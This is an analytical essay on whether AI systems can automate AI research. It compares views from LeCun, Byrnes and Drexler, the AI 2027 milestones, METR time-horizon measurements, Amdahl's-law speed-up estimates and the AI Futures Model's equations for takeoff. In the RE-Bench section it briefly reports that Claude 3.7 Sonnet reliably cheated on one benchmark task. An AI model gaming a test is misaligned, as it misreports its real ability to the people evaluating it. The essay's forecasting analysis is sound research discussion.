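Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is the best-known of them. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he argues that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice because people already have a model of how the physical world behaves. This lets them imagine the result of an action without trying it. He thinks machines need such a model too, and that text is a poor source for one. He proposes systems that learn largely from video and other sensory data. They would predict an abstract summary of what happens next, leaving out unpredictable details such as the movement of every leaf. To plan, they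 would search for actions whose predicted results meet a goal.

LeCun has also argued in talks that language models can't stay correct over long outputs because they produce one token at a time. If each token has an independent chance *e* of being a mistake the model can't recover from, the chance that *n* tokens contain no such mistake is (1 − *e*)^*n*. With *e* at 0.1%, that is 37% for 1,000 tokens and about 0.005% for 10,000. Coding agents are largely a counterexample to this argument. They can often recover from mistakes by testing and correcting their work, and the best models now complete software tasks that take people many hours.

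His point about learning from little experience is harder to dismiss. GPT-6 Astra's efficiency on the ARC-AGI-3 games counts against it, but someone learning to drive has to act in a physical world that keeps changing while they decide what to do.

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, says he expects AGI to come from a different kind of AI that learns more like the human brain. People developed language, science and technology without earlier examples to imitate, so he infers that the brain runs a powerful and fairly compact learning algorithm that language models lack. He expects the new kind of AI not to depend on training data for its abilities, and to need very little compute to get from a blank start to AGI. Researchers could then test changes quickly, which is one reason he expects a sudden jump to superintelligence after the right design appears.

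Genewein and colleagues describe a related worry, the "abstraction barrier". They think a modern language model trained on just as much text, but only on science from before Newton, would be very unlikely to reach general relativity without concepts such as universal gravitation. A model trained on today's AI research might be just as unlikely to find whatever comes after it.

Genewein and colleagues also report a fairly broad consensus that the current approach, with its frozen parameters, can't reach AGI as it stands. But they distinguish replacing the approach from extending it, and they think AGI could come from extensions such as learning during use and better memory, which researchers are already trying to add. Anthropic concedes that good research judgement might never come from scaling and might require a successor to the transformer, though it considers a stall unlikely.

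### Can fast coders find a new design?

One reply to LeCun and Byrnes is that coding agents can work on other designs too. Genewein and colleagues make this point, saying that AI systems weaker than AGI may speed up the search for a new approach.

Testing a new design can take little compute. The transformer's 6.3× advantage was measurable at 10¹⁵ operations, which an H100 could perform in less than a second at its advertised peak speed. The comparison used a modern, well-tuned transformer, so the first version would have shown a smaller advantage. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations in the pretraining of two leading models and estimates that half of them would still have been possible if nobody had been allowed more than eight H100s. Byrnes's own assumption strengthens the reply, since a large number of agents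 could test designs that need little compute.

Small-scale tests are useful only if they identify the right candidates. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some methods do worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that researchers would have to test such a method at many scales to know how good it is. If agents tried 10,000 designs at 10¹⁹ operations each, the total would be 10²³ operations, which a large company could easily supply. But a method that overtakes the transformer only beyond 10¹⁹ operations would still look like a failure.

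A brain-like design is also at a disadvantage in such a search because a half-finished version might score nothing on today's benchmarks. One more adjustment to a transformer might gain half a point, so a system that keeps whatever scores best would always choose the adjustment.

Somebody also has to propose the design. The Claude agents in the supervision experiment needed people to keep their ideas varied, and neural architecture search only combines parts that people specified. AI systems that code quickly would help a researcher who already had a promising idea for a new kind of AI, but there is much less evidence that they would come up with such an idea themselves.

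### Drexler's many specialised services

Both sides of this dispute tend to imagine a single capable system that designs its successor. Eric Drexler, best known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks AI R&D can be automated without one. He developed this idea, which he called "comprehensive AI services", in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*.

Drexler's *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* begins with programs such as Theano, which nobody would call intelligent. Researchers used to work out the formulas for adjusting a network's parameters by hand for every new type of model. These programs automated that work, and many more people could then build neural networks. Other tools now choose training settings, search for network designs or write kernels. Each removes one obstacle, and some are AI systems that benefit from the research they speed up. Drexler says that removing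 one obstacle brings only a small gain, but removing all of them would be revolutionary.

Drexler regards coordinating the tools as one more task that can be automated, and he concludes that "nothing hinges on the generality of any tool".

If he is right, anyone looking for the boundary would have to examine a whole organisation rather than one system at a time. A company could have an automated process that designs AI even if none of the hundred narrow tools in it, including its coding agent, could do so alone. One way to test whether AI could build AI would be to measure how much work people in the organisation still do between the start of a project and a finished model.

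Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would outcompete tools, partly because an agent can choose what to learn and what to compute next. This older argument also applies to Drexler's services. Drexler acknowledges that some people expect his collection of services to collapse into a single powerful agent, but he answers that efforts against this are strong and probably adequate.

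Developments since 2019 have partly contradicted Drexler, because the most useful coding tools turned out to be general language models. Genewein and colleagues observe that specialisation in today's groups of agents is often superficial, since the "specialists" tend to be one general model with different instructions. Such groups often gain efficiency from working in parallel rather than from specialising. Drexler grants that language models are general in a more integrated way, and that they can write code, use tools and help train other models.

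His logical point holds, because a general model can do a limited job inside a larger process. But he makes coordination sound easier than it is. Coordinating AI research includes deciding which results to believe and which projects to drop, and agents have done badly at both. A service that coordinated research well would need much of the breadth that he says no tool requires.

### What would separate these views

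The overall rate of AI progress can't settle the matter. Companies are adding chips and coding agents at the same time, so faster progress could come from either. More specific observations would count against each position:

| Position | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Incremental work is enough (Clark, Anthropic) | Agents take over nearly all the engineering, but models trained with a fixed amount of compute stop improving |
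| Language models lack a model of the world (LeCun) | Language models learn unfamiliar physical tasks with as little practice as people need |
| AGI needs a brain-like algorithm (Byrnes) | Extended versions of today's models found new fields of science without human guidance |
| No general agent is necessary (Drexler) | Collections of specialised tools keep losing to one general agent with the same budget |

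LeCun and Byrnes could both be right about AGI while Clark is right about the next several years, because language models may improve a great deal before reaching whatever limit they have.

A more direct experiment would be to train a model only on text from before June 2017, when the transformer paper appeared, and ask it to improve on LSTMs. Researchers had already added attention, the transformer's main ingredient, to older networks, so the model would know about attention but not the transformer. If it found a design whose advantage over LSTMs grew with compute, that would be strong evidence that an AI can make the kind of discovery that Clark's argument does not depend on. A failure would be harder to interpret, because a model trained on so little text might be too weak.

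Laboratories could also look for such discoveries in current work by measuring how much compute each improvement proposed by agents saves at several scales. Most improvements save the same proportion at every scale, while the transformer's saving grew. Clark and Anthropic expect an uncreative AI to produce many improvements with constant savings. If agents proposed even one with a growing saving, without human direction, that would suggest they had begun to contribute large ideas as well.

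## Milestones that separate a coder from a researcher

Forecasters need milestones with stated conditions to judge how close AI is to doing its own research, and both they and AI companies have written some. These milestones differ most in whether they require research judgement, so a system can meet one and fall well short of another.

### The milestones in AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over coding at a leading company in March 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Two supplements define the steps to superintelligence. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when an AI coder will arrive, and *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimates what will happen afterwards.

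| Milestone | Decisive words | Date in the scenario | Median forecast if the coder arrives in March 2027 (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | "the job of the best human coder on tasks involved in AI research" | March 2027 | Assumed |
| Superhuman AI researcher | "the job of the best human AI researcher" | August 2027 | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | "vastly better than the best human researcher at AI research" | November 2027 | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) |

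The full definitions add conditions on speed and cost. A company has a superhuman coder if 5% of its computing power can run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, and each agent finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A company with 400 research engineers would need to run 12,000 agents, each doing in one working day the coding that its best engineer does in six weeks. An agent that was as good as the best engineer but no faster or cheaper wouldn't count.

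The superhuman coder's tasks include "experiment implementation but not ideation/prioritization", so the definition doesn't require research judgement. Lifland and Jurkovic nevertheless expected the first superhuman coder to have at least as much research judgement as the median researcher at a leading AI company. Lifland later explained that coding projects that take people months are often vague and rarely produce intermediate results that a program can check. Training an AI to do them therefore poses much the same problem as training it to do research, and he expects AI to master coding only a little before it masters less clearly defined skills.

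A superhuman AI researcher must have the judgement of the best human researcher, with the same advantages in speed and numbers. Kokotajlo and Lifland considered what might still be missing when the coder arrives, and how long people would need to supply it without AI help or more training compute:

- **Nothing (15%).** The first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher, or nearly one. People are bad at guessing which skills machines will find hard, and a great scientist may differ from a great engineer mainly in knowledge.
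- **New training tasks that need no extra compute (25%).** People would need about two years to build them.
- **New training tasks that need much more compute (30%).** The tasks might involve large teams of agents on long research projects. This would take about five years.
- **A scientific advance (30%).** Research might require learning from less data, or a training method that works without checkable answers. This would also take about five years.

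They expected superhuman coders to speed up this work so much that the median gap shrank to about four months. The 15% is their estimate of the chance that coding and research turn out not to be separate stages. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested in 2026 did all the engineering in two research projects but judged the results badly. This is some evidence against that possibility, although those agents were far from superhuman coders.

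A superintelligent AI researcher exceeds the best human researcher by twice the gap between the median researcher and the best, measured on a logarithmic scale. Ryan Greenblatt guessed that the best employee of an AI company is ten times better than the median employee at getting results from compute. If so, a superintelligent AI researcher would be 10 × 10 = 100 times better than the best employee.

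### What the job of an AI researcher includes

In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, snewman, a user of the discussion forum LessWrong, objected that producing a better model involves far more than what people with the job title "AI researcher" do. It also involves work such as building datasets, evaluations and simulated environments, probably with help from experts in fields such as health care. He argued that this other work would hold back progress because, under Amdahl's law, the parts of a process that nobody speeds up limit the speed of the whole.

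Greenblatt, who did not help write the scenario, replied that each milestone refers to the system's weakest relevant ability, so a superhuman AI researcher has to outperform people at whatever task would otherwise hold up the work. He first said that it must be better than people "at basically everything except vision", then softened this to being competitive with the best human experts at basically everything else. Snewman answered that he would never have guessed this from the name, which he called a very bad term for such a system.

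He also asked whether the system would have to be a superhuman creative writer to improve the creative writing of future models. Greenblatt didn't think so, since human researchers improve models at things they can't do well themselves. He expected the system to match people at most basic mental abilities, including learning from limited experience, so it could pick up specialist knowledge as needed.

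*Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, snewman's follow-up, quotes Lifland's reply. Lifland said the milestones cover everything researchers and engineers at AI companies currently do to make AI better at AI R&D, except perhaps collecting data. He thought the exact list mattered less than snewman did, because research judgement is the key skill and carries over fairly well between subjects. He also thought an AI that was superhuman at long research projects would have general skills in planning and persistence. Lifland agreed that the authors had not justified this thoroughly, because they "didn't get around to it".

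Snewman withdrew his objection about Amdahl's law. If a system has to be superhuman at every activity that could hold up the work, the definition leaves out no slow activity. But a system that broad should take longer to build, and people would have to build the first one without its help, so he instead questioned how soon the milestones could arrive.

The reply makes the definition consistent but the milestone much harder to reach than its name suggests. The exception for data could be large. Patel and Han attributed about two thirds of the compute savings in their experiments on small models to data, though much of that share came from filtering text, which researchers already do.

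### Extrapolating time horizons

Forecasts of the coder milestone have relied mostly on measurements by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR gives skilled people and AI models the same tasks, mostly in software, and records how long the people take. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes at a stated success rate. If a model succeeds at half of the tasks that take people two hours, its 50% horizon is two hours.

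Lifland and Jurkovic started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in March 2025. They estimated that the horizon was doubling every 4.5 months, and that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about six weeks (Jurkovic) or ten years (Lifland). If the doubling time *d* stays constant, the wait is

wait = *d* × log₂(horizon needed / horizon now)

They also considered a faster trend, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. All future doublings together then take

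*d* × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = *d* / (1 − 0.9) = 10*d*

which is 45 months. On this trend, the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028, whatever length a superhuman coder needs. The following dates assume 2,000 working hours a year:

| Horizon needed | Doublings from 15 minutes | Date with constant doublings | Date if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks (250 hours) | 10.0 | December 2028 | August 2027 |
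| Ten years (20,000 hours) | 16.3 | April 2031 | April 2028 |

The full forecast also adjusted for speed and cost, unreleased models, and AI's help with research. In April 2025, its median was 2027 for both forecasters. The assumption about doublings has a large effect, and so does the horizon needed if the doublings don't get shorter. Lifland's 80% interval for that horizon ran from one month to 1,200 years.

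In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explains why he expects each doubling of AI's time horizon to take less time than the last. An AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which doubling at a steady rate would never reach. He also thinks that going from a 100-year task to a 500-year task takes fewer new skills than going from one minute to five. If he is right, a model's success rate should eventually fall less steeply as tasks get longer. He said this did not seem to be happening yet.

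His argument makes it plausible that the trend will eventually bend upwards, but it can't show when. Lifland named the shape of that bend as one of the method's two biggest limitations. The other is that people disagree greatly about how capable an automated coder has to be.

### What METR's measurements can show now

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated the 50% horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months over the full period since 2019. A correction in March lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. METR later measured horizons of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

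METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, and METR described its June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust. Reliable measurements therefore stop well short of the range that matters for the milestone. A working year is seven doublings beyond 16 hours, and forecasters usually require an 80% success rate, which makes the horizon shorter. METR could add longer tasks, but Kokotajlo points out that the longer the tasks are, the more it costs to write them and pay people to attempt them.

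The measure can also make models look weaker than they are. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Lifland and worked at METR at the time, pointed out that the human times come only from people who succeeded. Suppose only one person in 10,000 can do a certain kind of task, and that person takes an hour. A model that succeeds at 30% of such tasks has a 50% horizon below one hour on them, even though it does better than almost everyone.

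The horizon wouldn't measure research judgement even if the tasks were longer or better calibrated, because somebody has already chosen each task and decided what counts as success. The model never has to work out whether a task is worth doing. To forecast an AI researcher, Kokotajlo and his colleagues picked a horizon and guessed how skilled a model with that horizon would be at selecting experiments. Kokotajlo said he was less comfortable with that guess than with one based on how much AI speeds up engineers.

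### From research tests to production work

Lifland and Jurkovic's second method starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI R&D tasks that a program can score, such as making a kernel faster. People get up to eight hours for each task. The forecasters used five of the seven tasks, leaving out one because models could succeed by luck and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it. They predicted that AI would match the best people on those five in 2026, then estimated how much further it would have to go to become a superhuman coder.

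FutureSearch, a forecasting company that co-wrote the supplement, used the same method but expected the remaining steps to take much longer. The table gives median estimates in months, assuming the pace of progress in 2024.

| What the AI must also manage | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Changes of over 20,000 lines in a codebase of over 500,000 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
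| Vague instructions and no tests supplied | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects that affect one another | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| The actual projects of AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| The required speed and cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The medians add up to about 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for FutureSearch. Adding medians is not strictly correct, but the totals show roughly how much the forecasters disagree. After considering factors outside the method, they gave median dates of 2030, 2028 and 2033 for the superhuman coder.

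Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch says the largest disagreement was about feedback. If a task takes a person six months, he finds it hard to imagine developers taking much less time than that to build an AI that can do it, because they might need six months to produce examples or check the results. He also thinks very large code changes differ in kind from small ones, so a trend in the number of lines may not continue. He considers communication the most likely unforeseen difficulty. Even when people set the research direction, a team of agents has to decide which approach to try, who does what, and how to combine their work.

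Lifland replied to similar criticism from snewman that the forecast already included these gaps, so the dispute is about their size. He and Jurkovic estimated the feedback gap from how much worse models did on RE-Bench when they couldn't keep the best of several attempts. Schwarz doubted that multiple attempts would help much with real projects. He also quoted the forecasters' admission that progress on easily graded tests had repeatedly surprised them, while its practical effect had been smaller than they expected.

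Later evidence supports both sides. Claude's success rate in Anthropic's most open-ended coding sessions rose by 50 percentage points in the six months to May 2026, though another Claude model graded the sessions. If that figure is roughly right, AI is learning to work from vague instructions faster than FutureSearch expected. But the AI Futures Project found mistakes that had made the 2025 forecast predict progress too early, including a bug that accounted for about nine months. By December 2025, Lifland thought his own, more cautious median of 2030 looked better than the December 2028 date the forecast's method had produced.

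The scenario's date was always earlier than most of its authors' median forecasts. One of them explains in *Comments on AI 2027* that 2027 was roughly the single most likely year for each author, and had been Kokotajlo's median when the project began. By publication, his median was early 2028.

### The automated coder

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has a new headline milestone, the automated coder, which can do all of a company's coding, "replacing the project's entire coding staff". The coder doesn't have to be 30 times as fast or as numerous as people. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) restates the milestone as the point when an AI company "would rather lay off all of their human software engineers" than give up AI for that work.

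This choice compares AI without engineers to engineers without AI. Kokotajlo estimates that when the milestone arrives, AI will make a company's engineers about 20 times as productive as they would be alone. At that point, AI alone would only just match the engineers alone, so a company that fired its engineers would lose about 95% of its coding output. A company could therefore meet the definition while its engineers were still extremely valuable. It would have no reason to make the choice, so outsiders would have to infer from productivity figures that the milestone had arrived.

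The project also redefined the superhuman AI researcher as a system that can fully automate AI R&D, making human researchers obsolete. Its judgement must match what the company would have if all its researchers were as skilled as its best one. The new model tracks judgement separately from coding because better coding lets a company run experiments faster, while better judgement lets it learn more from each experiment. This separation is closer to the distinction between engineering and research than the 2025 definitions were, but the scale for judgement is based largely on surveys and on how quickly AI has passed through the human range in other fields.

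Median forecasts for when the automated coder will arrive have moved both later and earlier. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's median was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. In April 2026, they moved these to mid-2028 and mid-2030, mainly because METR's time horizons were growing faster than they had assumed. Kokotajlo had also thought an automated coder would need an 80% time horizon of three years, but Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him enough that he cut this to one year.

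A later update, in the summer of 2026, moved the forecasts only slightly earlier but changed the method. The AI Futures Project now gives the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers. A simplified version assumes that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's estimates are an uplift of 2 today, 20 at the milestone, and a doubling time of five months for the part above 1:

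5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

That puts the date in the spring of 2028, but it depends heavily on today's uplift, which nobody knows well. A METR study found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR considers too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. In an internal survey, Anthropic employees' estimates averaged about 4. At the same growth rate, the forecast is 33 months if uplift starts at 1.2 and 13 months if it starts at 4.

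Brendan Halstead, another of the project's forecasters, gives a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. All these forecasts now assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown would not count against them.

Like time horizons, coding uplift is a poor measure of research judgement. Halstead mentions a more direct test. Preliminary results from P-Zero Research suggest that Claude Opus 5 matches human experts in research judgement on tasks with checkable answers. If these results hold up, models' research judgement may not lag far behind their coding. But the questions with checkable answers are mainly ones like which of two experiments will work better, so the test may not show whether a model can choose a worthwhile research question.

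### The companies' own yardsticks

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". Its *Research acceleration* describes the intern as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system works under human direction, and "people still set our research priorities". The definition covers research tasks as well as coding, but it doesn't require the system to replace anyone or to work at a particular speed or cost.

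Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) reports that more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention. The intern can still meet a definition that allows human direction, but it is considerably less independent than the automated coder. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That system would resemble the AI Futures Project's researcher only if it could also set priorities.

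Anthropic measures the share of its AI R&D that Claude "leads" instead of setting a threshold. Its R&D Automation Index, published in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, shows that share rising from under 1% in February to 26% in August. People still choose the goals of this work and supervise it, so even a share of 100% wouldn't show that Claude could choose research questions. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and the models may overrate Claude's part in the work. A constant bias would inflate both figures, so it wouldn't easily explain such a large rise.

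Claude's share of the work can also grow because the mix of work changes. Suppose Claude leads 10 of 100 equally weighted tasks. If staff then add 20 tasks that were never worth doing by hand, and Claude leads all of them, its share rises from 10% to 25% (30 of 120). Yet Claude has become no better at the original 100 tasks, and people have handed over no more of them.

Clark's milestone is an AI that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor", which he thinks is more likely than not by the end of 2028. The AI would have to do this without human involvement, so neither OpenAI's intern nor work that Claude leads under supervision would qualify. But it wouldn't have to match the best human researchers. A system that slowly and expensively produced a slightly better model would count, even if its choice of experiments was mediocre.

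## How much AI progress speeds up when only coding is automated

A company with an automated coder would still need people to choose experiments and interpret the results, and chips to run the experiments on. Its AI would improve faster, but the overall speed-up would be smaller than the speed-up in coding, because the other steps would take as long as before. How much smaller depends on how much of the work is coding, and on whether more code can make up for a shortage of chips or judgement.

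### Amdahl's law

A formula that computer designers call Amdahl's law gives a first estimate. Suppose a research project takes one unit of time, and coding takes up a fraction *f* of it. If coding becomes *s* times as fast, it takes *f*/*s*, while the rest of the project still takes 1 − *f*. The speed-up is the old time divided by the new time:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

If coding is half of the work and becomes 8 times as fast, the whole project goes 1/(0.5 + 0.0625) = 1.78 times as fast. If coding is 80% of the work, the speed-up is 1/(0.2 + 0.1) = 3.3. If coding is a fraction *f* of the work, the other steps still take 1 − *f* of the original time, so the speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 − *f*) however fast coding gets.

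| Share of time spent on coding | Coding 8 times as fast | Coding 100 times as fast | Coding takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.78 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.3 | 4.8 | 5 |

The share has to be measured in time rather than lines typed, so a week-long training run counts as a week even if nobody types anything while it runs.

The formula also assumes that the company keeps doing the same projects in the same way, one step after another, and that faster coding leaves the other steps unchanged. But faster coding can slow the other steps. If staff have to check much more code, and this raises the non-coding part from 20% to 30% of the original time, the speed-up falls from 3.3 to 1/(0.3 + 0.1) = 2.5.

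A company can also do better than the formula by choosing different projects. Suppose its current projects each take ten days, five of them spent on coding, and are worth 10 points. It has neglected another kind that also takes ten days, nine of them spent on coding, but is worth only 6 points. Once coding is 8 times as fast, the first kind takes 5.6 days and yields 1.78 points a day, while the second takes 2.1 days and yields 2.8 points a day. By switching, the company gets 2.8 times its old output, which exceeds the limit of 2 that Amdahl's law sets for the original projects.

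Code can sometimes replace compute. If a project is half coding and half waiting for experiments, and AI makes the coding 8 times as fast, the whole project goes 1.78 times as fast. But engineers might then write twice as much code in order to run experiments half as long. The project would take 0.25 + 2 × 0.0625 = 0.375 of its original time, making it 2.7 times as fast.

### The multipliers in *AI 2027*

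Kokotajlo and Lifland used this kind of adjustment when they estimated how much a superhuman coder would speed up research. They express the speedup as a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 5 means that a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as it would in five weeks without it, using nearly the same computing power.

| Milestone | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 |
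| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 |

The multiplier applies only to algorithmic progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that about half of current AI progress comes from growth in training compute. If that half continues at its old rate, a multiplier of 5 makes overall AI progress about three times as fast (0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1).

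They expect a superhuman coder to make the coding itself about 100 times as fast. Under Amdahl's law, an overall speed-up of 5 would then require coding to take up 81% of the time. Kokotajlo and Lifland instead considered what a company could do with its chips if code cost almost nothing:

| Change | Estimated effect on the speed of research |
|---|---|
| Temporarily giving most of the chips to the most urgent project | 1.5 to 3 |
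| Redesigning experiments to use less compute | 1.2 to 2 |
| Catching bugs before a run and stopping failed runs early | 1.2 to 2 |
| Testing more variables in each experiment | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Blind spots shared by identical copies of the coder | 0.8 to 1 |

The first change is the largest. Today, a team given all of the company's chips instead of a fifth might go only 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would often sit idle while the team wrote code. If the code were ready almost immediately, the team could go about 5 times as fast. Multiplying the logarithmic midpoints of the five ranges gives 5.8, which Kokotajlo and Lifland rounded down to 5.

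They call the result a guess, and their method seems to overestimate. When they applied it to the superhuman AI researcher, it gave a multiplier of 417, which they rejected as too high. In a survey, five current or former employees of leading AI companies gave estimates for separate improvements that typically multiplied to 14, but their direct estimates of the overall effect averaged about 5. If the estimate for the coder is too high by a similar factor, the real multiplier would be about 2.

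For the superhuman AI researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland used other methods. One starts with a company whose staff all work 30 times as fast. They would have only a thirtieth of the usual compute for each hour they worked, which the forecasters thought would cut their pace to 22% of what it would otherwise be. The speed-up is then 30 × 0.22, or about 7. The forecasters raised this to 26 by adding more copies, bringing everyone to the level of the best researcher and subtracting something for lack of diversity. The 22% is also rough. It comes from informal polls about working with a tenth of the compute, and the forecasters adjusted the results downwards because most respondents did less compute-intensive work than researchers at leading companies.

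The higher multipliers depend on research judgement. Eight current or former researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind estimated how much faster their company would progress if every employee were as good as its best one instead of its median one. The median estimate was 6.25 times faster, with a factor of 3.25 coming from choosing better experiments. A superintelligent AI researcher is better than the best person by twice the gap between the best and the median, so Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied 25 by about 10 (3.25²).

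### Does Amdahl's law rule these numbers out?

Kokotajlo and Lifland anticipated the objection that tasks nobody can speed up will limit progress. They replied that research can advance faster without any task getting faster, if researchers choose better experiments. For example, suppose running experiments takes half the research time and AI doesn't speed it up. If AI picks experiments that are each four times as informative, progress is still four times as fast.

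In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, snewman answered that this works only if progress is the product of two factors, speed and choice. He argued that better choices can't make up for every slow activity in AI R&D. In his experience, Amdahl's law often becomes a problem at speed-ups as small as 2x. He described a forecast of a 2,000x speed-up as "pricing to perfection", because it fails if even a small activity stays slow. He also expected skill at choosing experiments to come well after skill at carrying them out.

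He later dropped the objection because the forecasters define a superhuman AI researcher so broadly. That reason doesn't apply to the superhuman coder, which doesn't have to choose experiments. The reply about better experiments therefore supports the multipliers of 25 and above more than the multiplier of 5, which depends mainly on how much more fast coding can get out of a fixed supply of chips.

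Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* gives an example of how separate gains could combine into a speed-up of 2,500:

10 (better choice of experiments) × 5 (more learned from each) × 2 (fewer wasted by bugs) × 25 (less compute for each) = 2,500

The first two factors depend on research judgement. Avoiding bugs is a coding skill, and saving compute partly requires coding skill. Without the first two factors, the total would be at most 50, and nearly all of that would come from the claim that experiments could use 25 times less compute.

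### The AI Futures Model

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the model behind the automated coder milestone. The model divides the future into three stages, which all use the same equations:

1. AI takes over coding, until the automated coder arrives.
2. AI's research judgement improves, until AI can replace the human researchers too.
3. AI improves itself, until it approaches the limits of intelligence or progress slows down for lack of compute.

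The main measure of capability is effective compute, *E*, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, *S*. As *E* rises, AI can do a larger share of coding tasks. Extra work on one task only slightly makes up for less work on another. If AI does half of the tasks at almost no cost and the engineers move to the other half, the company's coding labour is multiplied by 2.8, compared with 2 under Amdahl's law.

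The next equation combines coding labour, *L*, with the compute available for experiments, *C*, to give *X*, the rate at which the company gets through experiments. All three equal 1 at the start:

*X* = (*w* × *C*^(0.65*ρ*) + (1 − *w*) × *L*^(0.5*ρ*))^(1/*ρ*)

The weight on compute is *w*. The exponent 0.5 means that 100 times as much coding labour helps only as much as making the coding 10 times as fast, because many coders working in parallel get in one another's way. The exponent 0.65 gives compute diminishing returns too. The parameter *ρ* determines how well labour and compute can replace each other. The forecasters' median for *ρ* is about −0.155, and any negative value means neither can fully replace the other.

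Research effort is *X* multiplied by research judgement, *T*. Software then improves at the rate

d*S*/d*t* = *S*^(1 − *β*) × *T* × *X*

where *β* measures how much harder improvements become as software gets better. A better *S* raises *E*, which improves both coding and judgement, and the loop starts again.

### Why chips become the limit

The equation for *X* shows what happens when coding labour becomes abundant. The table uses *w* = 0.7, chosen only for illustration.

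| Change | Rate of experiments |
|---|---|
| 100 times the coding labour | 1.8 |
| 10,000 times the coding labour | 2.9 |
| 1,000,000 times the coding labour | 4.1 |
| Unlimited coding labour | 10 |
| 100 times the compute, same coding labour | 7.0 |

The first hundredfold increase in coding labour less than doubles the rate of experiments, while a hundredfold increase in compute multiplies it by 7. Since *ρ* is negative, the labour term shrinks towards zero as *L* grows, leaving only the compute term. After that, more code can't help unless the company gets more chips or chooses better experiments.

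This limit is very uncertain. The forecasters' 90% interval for the speed of research with unlimited coding labour runs from 2 to 201 times the normal rate. The low end is the speedup Amdahl's law gives if coding was half of the work and now took no time, while the high end would mean that automating coding alone transforms the field.

Lifland thinks the model may overstate the shortage of chips, because a company with vast amounts of labour could turn to research that needs less compute. Partly for this reason, he raised his estimate of how quickly superintelligence would follow the automated coder.

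The new model also predicts a smaller speedup from AI's help before coding is fully automated than the 2025 forecast did. This is a large part of why its median date for full automation of coding was three to five years later. The forecasters say these changes to the model changed their views more than any new data did.

### When better judgement could run away

Once chips limit the rate of experiments, judgement becomes the main way to speed up research. The AI Futures forecasters call the extreme case a "taste-only singularity", in which progress keeps accelerating through better research judgement, without better coding or more compute.

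Write *m* for the number of doublings in judgement that each doubling of effective compute brings. With compute and the rate of experiments fixed, *T* grows in proportion to *S*^*m*, so

d*S*/d*t* ∝ *S*^(1 − *β*) × *S*^*m*

Dividing by *S* gives the growth rate, which is proportional to *S*^(*m* − *β*). If *m* is greater than *β*, the growth rate rises as software gets better, because judgement improves faster than the remaining ideas get harder to find. If *m* is smaller than *β*, it falls.

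Each doubling of *S* takes 2^(*β* − *m*) times as long as the one before. With *β* = 0.5 and *m* = 0.6, each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last, and the equation implies infinitely many doublings within 15 times the length of the first. In reality, physical limits would end this acceleration. With *m* = 0.4, each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last, so progress slows but never stops.

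An automated coder raises *X* and shortens every doubling, but it doesn't determine whether each doubling is shorter than the last, because coding labour doesn't appear in the condition *m* > *β*. The model therefore gives a reason to distinguish an AI that codes, which brings a jump in speed that levels off when chips run short, from one that does research, which could bring lasting acceleration.

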